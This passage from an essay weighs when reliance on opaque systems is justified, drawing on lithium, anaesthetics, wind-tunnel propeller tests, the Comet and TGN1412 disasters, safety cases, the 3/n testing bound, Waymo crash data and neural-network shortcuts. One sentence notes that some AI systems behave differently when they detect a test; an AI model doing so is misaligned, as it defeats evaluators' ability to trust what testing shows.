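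A new way of measuring lithium in the blood made the drug much safer. Mogens Schou, a Danish psychiatrist, found in experiments on dogs that he could give it safely if he kept the blood level within a range he established by trial. Researchers have since reported many biochemical effects of lithium, but others have often failed to replicate them. Several drugs that seem to work quite differently also stabilise mood, which makes it harder to tell which of lithium's effects matter.

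The dentist William Morton first publicly demonstrated ether as a general anaesthetic in Boston on 16 October 1846, while a surgeon removed a tumour from a patient's neck. Around 1900, researchers proposed that anaesthetics work by dissolving in fatty substances. Researchers later focused on proteins in nerve cells and then on circuits in the brain, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review. The review also reports that more than 300 million people have a general anaesthetic each year. Scientists now know many of the molecules that these drugs affect, but *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, another 2025 review, reports that it is still unclear which of them matter most.

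An anaesthetist can make up for some of this ignorance by staying with the patient, watching their breathing and blood pressure, and adjusting the dose from minute to minute. A psychiatrist prescribing lithium can't watch the patient all day, but can order regular blood tests. Both doctors know which measurements signal trouble and what to do when those measurements change.

### How many drugs nobody can explain

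*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that a company can get a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration without knowing how the drug works, provided that it appears safe and has some benefit. A company that does know the mechanism may be able to shorten or skip some of its trials.

Unexplained drugs are less common than people sometimes suggest. Earlier reviews estimated that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known target, meaning the molecule in the body on which a drug acts, and that up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, checked these claims using a public database of 1,382 approved drugs, which gave no target for 127 of them. They set aside 49, including skin treatments and diagnostic agents, and compared the other 78 with chemicals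 whose targets were known. This suggested likely targets, many of which other scientists had already reported. After a literature search and an update to the database, only 13 drugs remained unexplained, about 1 per cent of the original list.

Even an accepted explanation can be wrong. The database listed histamine and muscarinic receptors as the main targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, but Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it and found no substantial effect on either. A correct target may also explain only part of what a drug does. Cloperastine was known to block histamine, which explains why it causes drowsiness but not why it suppresses coughs.

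*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8 per cent. For the European Medicines Agency the figure was 12 of 424, or about 3 per cent. So medicine does provide examples of justified reliance without an explanation, but they are exceptions, because scientists understand most drugs at least in part. Large neural networks have no comparable majority of explained cases.

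### Propellers without a theory

Engineers also measure what they cannot calculate. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, described an example in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. In 1916 aircraft designers had no theory that could accurately predict how well a propeller of a given shape would perform, so William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing model propellers in a wind tunnel.

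They described each propeller by five characteristics, such as the width of its blades and its pitch, which is how far it would advance in one turn if it moved through air like a screw through wood. They chose three values for the pitch and two for each of the others, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers. For each one they measured the thrust T and the power P needed to turn it while air flowed past at speed V. The efficiency is

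η = TV / P

which is the share of the power that goes into pulling the aircraft forward.

To apply results from model tests to full-size propellers, engineers needed to know when a model and a larger propeller of the same shape would behave alike. An analysis of the physical quantities involved suggested that efficiency depends mainly on the ratio V/(nD), where V is the airspeed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. For example, a nine-foot propeller that turns 30 times a second on an aircraft flying at 135 feet per second has a ratio of 135/(30 × 9) = 0.5. A three-foot model turning at the same rate has the same ratio in a wind of 45 feet per second. Designers could therefore look up the efficiency of a full-size propeller in the model results before building it.

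Vincenti used the case to show that engineering is more than applied science, because engineers can produce reliable knowledge where scientists have no adequate theory. But Durand and Lesley relied on some theory as well as observed regularity. Although they couldn't explain how the shape of a blade determined its thrust, they had theoretical reasons to think that results from a model would carry over to a larger propeller.

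Those reasons also had limits. In the example above, the tips of the full-size blades move at about 850 feet per second, roughly three quarters of the speed of sound, while the model's tips move a third as fast. Around 1920 other researchers found that blade sections lose lift and meet much more drag as they approach the speed of sound. Repeated tests of a slow-moving model cannot reveal this effect.

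### A materials scientist's defence of the black box

Elizabeth Holm, then a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended opaque methods in 2019. She had informally asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided deep learning, and most said they didn't know how to interpret the results. Holm replied that scientists and engineers already base many decisions on judgement and experience they can't fully explain, and she described three situations in which a black box is useful.

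Holm would use a black box when its mistakes do little harm compared with the value of its correct answers. Materials scientists study the internal structure of metals by outlining objects in microscope images, which is so tedious that they design research projects to avoid it. A trained network can do the outlining fairly well, and a few disputed pixels matter much less than months of a student's time. Holm would also use a black box when it gives the best results available, even if mistakes are serious, as in reading scans for cancer.

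Her third use is finding new questions to study. A network trained on images of the retina could tell men's eyes from women's, although no eye specialist had noticed a difference, and researchers began to study what the difference was. In such cases the network only has to identify something scientists can investigate by other means. Holm accepted that a black box cannot explain why a bridge collapsed, and warned that networks may be biased, easily fooled or useless outside the conditions in which they were trained. Other materials scientists think there is little reason to settle for a black box in their field, because standard software already includes methods for interpreting networks.

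### What else supported reliance

Durand and Lesley could learn much from 48 propellers because they varied only five characteristics and efficiency changed gradually between the values they tested. If one pitch gives an efficiency of 70 per cent and the next gives 74, a pitch halfway between will probably give about 72. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values that can vary, and a network's response to them need not be gradual. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier confidently give the wrong answer.

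The human body is more complicated than a propeller, but a doctor prescribing a drug controls only a few things, mainly the dose and how often the patient takes it. Researchers who randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo can also expect most other differences between the groups to average out. Lithium can be safe within one range of doses and lethal outside it, so doctors can rely on it only when it is used in a certain way.

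Engineers add safety margins by making a part stronger than it should ever need to be. A beam that can carry twice the expected load will still stand if they have underestimated the load by half. Such margins require a quantity, such as weight or dose, that gradually brings failure closer as it increases. A margin is harder to define for a network that labels photographs, because a photograph it gets wrong may look almost identical to one it gets right.

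According to Nguyen, testing in aeronautics confirms that a machine stays within limits that engineers understand from theory, while in medicine it produces reliable results despite partial understanding. In AI, he argues, careful testing often has to substitute for understanding. The propeller tests show that aeronautics once worked similarly, but with far fewer variables and a theory of how to scale the results.

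### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at a much greater pressure than the air outside, which stretched the metal skin on every flight. De Havilland designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times the normal pressure difference and tested it to twice the normal difference, a larger margin than the rules required. The company also tested a section of cabin for metal fatigue, the cracking that repeated loads cause. The section lasted for about 18,000 pressure cycles, many more than an aircraft would undergo in years of service.

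In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another fell into the sea near Naples after about 900. The two accidents killed 56 people. Investigators at Farnborough placed a third Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin and let it out to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. After the equivalent of 3,057 flights, the cabin split from a crack that had started at the corner of a window.

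The investigators also worked out why de Havilland's fatigue test had been misleading. The company had earlier used the same section of cabin to check that the structure could withstand twice the normal pressure. This had slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was greatest, and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been tested at that pressure.

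De Havilland's engineers had designed every part of the Comet, and they knew about metal fatigue. But they wrongly assumed that the test section resembled an aircraft in service, and a large margin against a single heavy load gave little protection against thousands of ordinary ones. The tank test exposed the fault through the cabin's behaviour, under conditions much closer to those of real flights. The mechanism, once understood, explained why the two tests gave different results, and gave later designers a reason not to run fatigue tests on a cabin that had already undergone a strength test.

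### The antibody TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received a new antibody, TGN1412, at about the same time. The company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were in intensive care with a life-threatening release of cytokines, the immune system's signalling molecules, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of drug development. All survived, some with permanent injuries.

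Monkeys had tolerated repeated doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without obvious serious harm. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of that dose, which looked like an enormous safety margin.

TeGenero also had a theory to support its tests. The antibody activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by attaching to CD28, a molecule on their surface. Experiments on mice suggested that this would mainly produce regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system. Monkeys seemed a good guide to people because the antibody attached to monkey T cells as readily as to human ones.

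It took scientists years to discover why the antibody had not harmed the monkeys. Some suspected that monkey CD28 differed slightly from human CD28. In 2008 *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reported that the part of the molecule outside the cell was identical to the human version in 25 monkeys. Yet when the antibody attached to the monkeys' T cells, it did not set off the calcium signal that it produced in human cells. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes an explanation that researchers proposed in 2010. In humans, T cells called effector memory cells carry CD28 and release large amounts of cytokines when the antibody activates them. In the monkeys these cells lack CD28, so the antibody cannot attach to them. *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review of antibody design,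 cautions that this explanation may be incomplete, because scientists seem to have underestimated the role of the end of the antibody that does not attach to CD28.

The large dose given to the monkeys therefore provided no protection. A safety margin helps only if the animals and the volunteers respond to the drug in the same way, and here the cells that caused the harm did not respond in the monkeys. The trial is strong evidence against relying on an observed regularity without knowing whether new cases are similar. It also supports London's view that theories can mislead, because a plausible but incomplete account of the mechanism had made the trial look safe.

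Even without a better theory, the doctors could probably have spared the other five volunteers by treating one and waiting. An official inquiry led by the scientist Gordon Duff recommended leaving an interval between doses for the first volunteers in such trials. It also recommended basing the first dose on an estimate of the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, which does require some knowledge of how the drug works.

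### Whether a trial needs a mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that A causes B in medicine, researchers normally have to establish both that A and B are correlated and that some mechanism links A to B and can account for the correlation. This is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. A correlation may have another source. Stained fingers and lung cancer, for example, are correlated because smoking causes both. A mechanism may exist but have no overall benefit because something else in the body counteracts it.

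In 2000 the physician Leonard Leibovici ran a deliberately absurd trial. He randomly divided 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and arranged for someone to pray for one group. The records showed that patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer can cure people several years in the past. Trials of ordinary drugs seem more convincing partly because we already believe that a chemical in the blood can affect the body.

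Critics such as Jeremy Howick reply that good trials can be enough. If researchers randomly assign patients to large groups and others repeat the result, the difference is very unlikely to have another explanation. On this view, Leibovici's result was probably a coincidence that a second trial would have exposed. Doctors were also right to believe that ether prevents pain before anyone knew how it worked.

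The critics can add that patients have died because doctors demanded a mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because it did not fit their theories of disease.

Defenders of the thesis distinguish knowing that a mechanism exists from knowing what it is. Ether's effects were so quick, large and repeatable that they were themselves good evidence of some mechanism. This answers the objection but makes the thesis less demanding, because if a good enough trial can show that a mechanism exists, the thesis does not require anyone to explain it.

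Knowledge of the mechanism matters more when doctors apply a result to people or treatments that the trial did not include. Belmaker does this with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that psychiatrists also use for bipolar disorder. Trials of carbamazepine are limited, so he also draws support from a larger trial, which found that a close chemical relative, oxcarbazepine, helps to prevent episodes. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one difficulty with such reasoning the extrapolator's circle. To know that monkeys are a good guide to people, scientists need to know that the relevant mechanisms are alike, but if they already understood the human mechanism that well, they would hardly need the monkeys. Steel thinks scientists can often avoid this problem by comparing only the stages of the mechanism at which monkeys and people are likely to differ, but with TGN1412, nobody had known to compare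 their effector memory cells.

Researchers can also run trials of opaque AI systems. In Sweden, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of a neural network that selected which scans needed a second reader. In results published in 2025, radiologists using the network detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. This is good evidence that the system helped to find cancers in that screening programme, whatever features of the scans it used. The trial alone doesn't show whether a hospital with different scanners or patients would get the same result.

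### What regulators accept in place of an explanation

Under the usual standard for aircraft software, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers can't do this for a trained neural network, which has no line of code for "recognise a runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data and the training. In guidance published in 2024, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test the network on separate data, and check that it still behaves correctly once installed on the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this approach.

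EASA asks for explainability mostly as information that people need for their work. Pilots need to know how far to trust an output, and investigators need records of what happened. In its guidance, EASA recognises that developers may not be able to explain a system's internals well enough, and lets them deal with the remaining risk in other ways, such as an independent monitor or a conventional backup.

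SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard takes a similar approach, with requirements for the data, the training process and the finished model. It concentrates on networks that stop learning before they enter service, so that engineers test the same system that will fly.

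The FDA, which also regulates medical devices, relies more heavily on clinical evidence. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first system to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. Draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, report how it performs for different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor it. Manufacturers may also submit a plan for future changes so that they can update the model within agreed limits without applying again each time. None of this requires explaining how the model's weights produce a diagnosis.

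Bank regulators come closest to asking for an explanation. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that influenced practice well beyond the United States. It told banks to have qualified people who had not built a model challenge its assumptions, to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and to assess its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design made sense for its purpose. Because companies selling models may not reveal how they work, the guidance also said that a bank might have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on seeing how the output changes with the input. Rules from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which took effect in May 2024, let banks treat poor explainability as one reason to put a model in a higher risk category, where it receives closer scrutiny.

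Banks have a particular reason to look at a model's assumptions. A lender can collect millions of loan records in a few good years without seeing a recession, so a model may have an excellent record that gives little evidence of how it will perform in one, when the bank most needs it to work.

### Safety cases

Engineers often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The developer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers also write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft.

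Suppose a developer wants to show that a network can safely help pilots find the runway from a camera image. The main claim might cover only daylight landings at certain airports. To support it, the developer would have to argue that the test images represent those landings, that the network's error rate on them is low enough, that the system detects when fog or darkness puts it outside those conditions, and that a separate navigation system will catch most of the remaining errors. An explanation of how the network recognises runways could strengthen the argument, for instance by showing that it depends on the runway's edges and not on a nearby car park. But the developer could also test that with images that don't include the car park.

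This format lets a reviewer see which claim each piece of evidence supports and which claims have none. A test on sunny days, for example, does not show that the system can recognise fog. The reviewer can then ask for another test, a narrower use or a better backup.

A safety case is only as good as the people who write and review it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its writers had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. He thought their work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

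## What passed tests show about untested cases

Thirty years of successful flights had persuaded people that the Nimrod was safe. Such a record is evidence, and statisticians can calculate how strongly it supports a claim of safety from the number of trials and how rare failures must be. The calculation holds only if future use resembles past use.

The parity argument's third premise is that people can observe a learned system in the same way and to the same degree as the familiar things they rely on. Some AI systems behave differently when they detect a test, which makes this premise harder to defend, but the premise has problems even for systems that don't.

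### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. It will pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time will pass 100 trials in a row about 37 per cent of the time, so 100 successes are weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent. A system with that failure rate will pass 300 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time.

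To find the general rule, we can ask what failure rate would make a clean record this unlikely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). So np is about the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, all n trials would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the tests. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

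This calculation uses no information about the system's internals, so it works equally well for a neural network, a drug or a lock. A network that classifies 3,000 randomly chosen documents without a mistake probably gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. That is good enough for many purposes, and an evaluator can collect the evidence in a few weeks.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a target for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a system that only just met this target would have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

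By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten this to about 340 years.

In the same period, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system only just met that target, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

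Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone should expect after seeing a clean record. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a tester has no good reason to trust a system beforehand, then after 1,000 hours without failing it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. She would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of lasting another billion. She could be more confident if she had good reason to trust the system before testing, but most of her confidence would then come from that reason and very little from the test.

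Engineers usually repair faults as testing reveals them, so they might try to predict a system's reliability by projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach its reliability target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

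Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 100 million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s by giving a million inputs to 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

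A company's good record with earlier products also gives only limited assurance about its next one. If its first eight systems all met the target, someone who started with no opinion about its methods should put the chance that the ninth will meet it at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that makes one decision a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, could be tested to their target in about 16 months. Flight controls don't qualify because they process ten or more inputs a second, but a network that does a slow job might, if testers also had a quick way to tell whether each answer was right.

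Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years after their first paper, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was correct. They also complained that people wrongly said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no one could show that software was reliable. They had shown only how much evidence a given claim needs, and the limit varies with the system.

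Some engineers instead concluded from the same arithmetic that nobody should put numbers on design faults, since asking for figures that can't be obtained encourages people to deceive themselves. Others thought regulators had been right to certify aircraft software based on good practice, without a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagreed about which practices would keep accidents rare enough, and that this is a question about probabilities. They saw more promise in evidence that a program contains no faults, which a proof might provide for a simple program.

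So observed behaviour was never enough to justify relying on software at this level, even when people had written every line of it. Engineers also use their knowledge of the design, and they build systems so that less depends on the software. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, they had to assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. An opaque network could work within an arrangement like this. But if a failure in the network alone could bring down an aircraft, passing tests would not come close to justifying its use.

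### The record of driverless cars

Fatal car crashes are common enough for driving records to provide evidence about how often they happen. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, according to a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least this safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do so. RAND warned in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that it might be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many were already on the road.

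We don't require such a record from a new driver, who will drive perhaps 850,000 miles in her life. We let her start because of what we know about millions of other drivers. Driverless cars can share a record more directly because they can all run the same software. But after each software update, some of the old record may no longer apply.

Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, published its latest figures in September. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that by the end of June Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, it calculates a reduction of 95 per cent,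 or 55 crashes, which implies that its cars were in about three and human drivers would have been in about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for crashes with injuries, because an estimated 32 per cent of these are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

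The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently studied part of this record, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The researchers had to decide which incidents a person would have reported, since companies then also had to report trivial scrapes. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

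The comparison has limits. It hardly ever snows where these cars operate, and Waymo's method does not adjust for the time of day, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in an equally modern car. It matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with old cars and distracted drivers too.

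The record shows much less about deaths. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but if we count this crash as one failure, the upper bound on the death rate is 4.7 divided by 271 million miles, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The injury data make it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but the data on deaths are not yet enough to show it.

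A very good average can also hide a recurring fault. In late 2025 officials found that Waymo's cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road. Waymo updated the software in all its cars by November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Cars meet stopped school buses so rarely in city driving that a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record.

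### When use differs from testing

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases that will arise in use. Suppose a network that detects pedestrians passes 3,000 tests, 30 of them in snow. The rule puts its failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But the 30 tests in snow only show that it fails in snow less than about 10 per cent of the time. In a city where 30 per cent of driving is in snow, the network's failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, 30 times the original bound. If none of the tests had been in snow, the results would have set no limit on its failure rate there.

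The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one street are closer to one test than to 3,000, because whatever makes the network succeed on the first frame will probably be present in the rest.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used in testing and the cases met in use. It can greatly reduce accuracy even when a person would hardly notice the difference. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes a test of detecting tumours in small patches of lymph node tissue, in which guessing would score 50 per cent. Hospitals stain and scan tissue slightly differently, and pathologists learn to ignore these differences. The researchers trained a network on slides from three hospitals. It was right about 93 per cent of the time on new patches from those hospitals, but only about 70 per cent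 on slides from another hospital.

Companies can sometimes respond to such a difference by limiting where they use a system. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Tucson.com found no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the company recognized the problem without a crash there.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

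A network may also depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. The best network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, measured by area under the curve, as Wu and Zhang did for their face classifier. Its score fell to 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

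About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher pneumonia score would have had an area under the curve of about 0.86. When the researchers selected X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both places, the network for detecting pneumonia did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the original hospitals.

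Testing the first network on a million more X-rays from the same two places would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on those. The 3/n rule and similar rules would have given a very precise estimate of the failure rate for the wrong group of patients.

Newer and more capable models have similar weaknesses. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft gave leading AI models medical exam questions with the images removed. On questions that doctors had judged impossible to answer without the image, several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, still chose the right answer from five options more than a third of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A high score on the full exam is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a model can read a scan.

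Even when the data contain no obvious shortcut, networks with the same test score may have learned different things. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification in 2020. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. The networks' accuracy typically differed by about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images and by more than two points on pixelated ones.

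R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. One copy got none of these right, and another got 66 per cent right. Someone choosing between these two copies by their standard test scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

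Underspecification can affect more than a few odd sentences. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity, and that law differed depending on which solar systems they looked at. An astronomer who knows Newton's law can also use it to predict the path of a spacecraft, but the transformer's equally good record with planets gives much less reason to expect that it could.

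This is a serious problem for the third premise. We can generalise from a few electrons because all electrons are alike, and from a short driving test because people's abilities tend to be correlated. The same number of successes supports a narrower prediction about a network, because the network could have produced them in many different ways, some of which will fail on other cases. However, the researchers exposed most of these faults by choosing better tests, such as X-rays from a third hospital or sentences with the nouns swapped. A user can recover much of what the premise claims if she knows which differences matter, tests the network across them, and doesn't use it in conditions she hasn't tested.

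### Proofs that a computer can check

These problems largely disappear when people can verify each output. Mathematics is the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is true, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Users still have to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps, since Lean lets authors mark an unproved step with the word "sorry". They also rely on the kernel being correct, but it is small enough for experts to examine, and independent checkers can confirm its results.

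It is harder to be sure that a formal statement matches what its author meant than to check its proof. In Lean, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0 if both are typed as natural numbers, so 3 − 5 = 0. A theorem that depends on ordinary subtraction may therefore be false in Lean, or true for a trivial reason. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, produced a valid Lean proof of a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. Mathematicians soon noticed that the version it solved was considerably easier than the one that remained unsolved.

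Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty about software in 1993. A proof shows that a program satisfies a formal description, but the description may leave out something about the real world, such as ice on the runway. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce mistakes within proofs, and Lean has done so. But no proof checker can detect what the description leaves out.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A reader can trust a result with a Lean proof after checking its statement and some definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, whereas for the other results she has to follow the whole argument or wait for someone who can. Two manuscripts may therefore deserve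 very different degrees of belief, even though the same model wrote both and its internals are equally opaque in each case.

Few of the tasks people give AI can be verified this way. Nobody can write a formal statement that is true exactly when a summary is fair or a diagnosis is correct. Programmers can prove some properties of code and test others, but someone still has to decide which properties matter.

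### When checking takes longer than producing

As AI systems produce more work, people may not have time to check it all. If an expert needed a week for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take her nearly 14 years. Formal proofs would save her most of that time, but the limit is harder to avoid for other kinds of work. A programmer who spends six hours writing a piece of code and two hours reviewing it could produce at most four times as much if an AI did all the writing. If reviewing unfamiliar code took her four hours, she could at most double her output.

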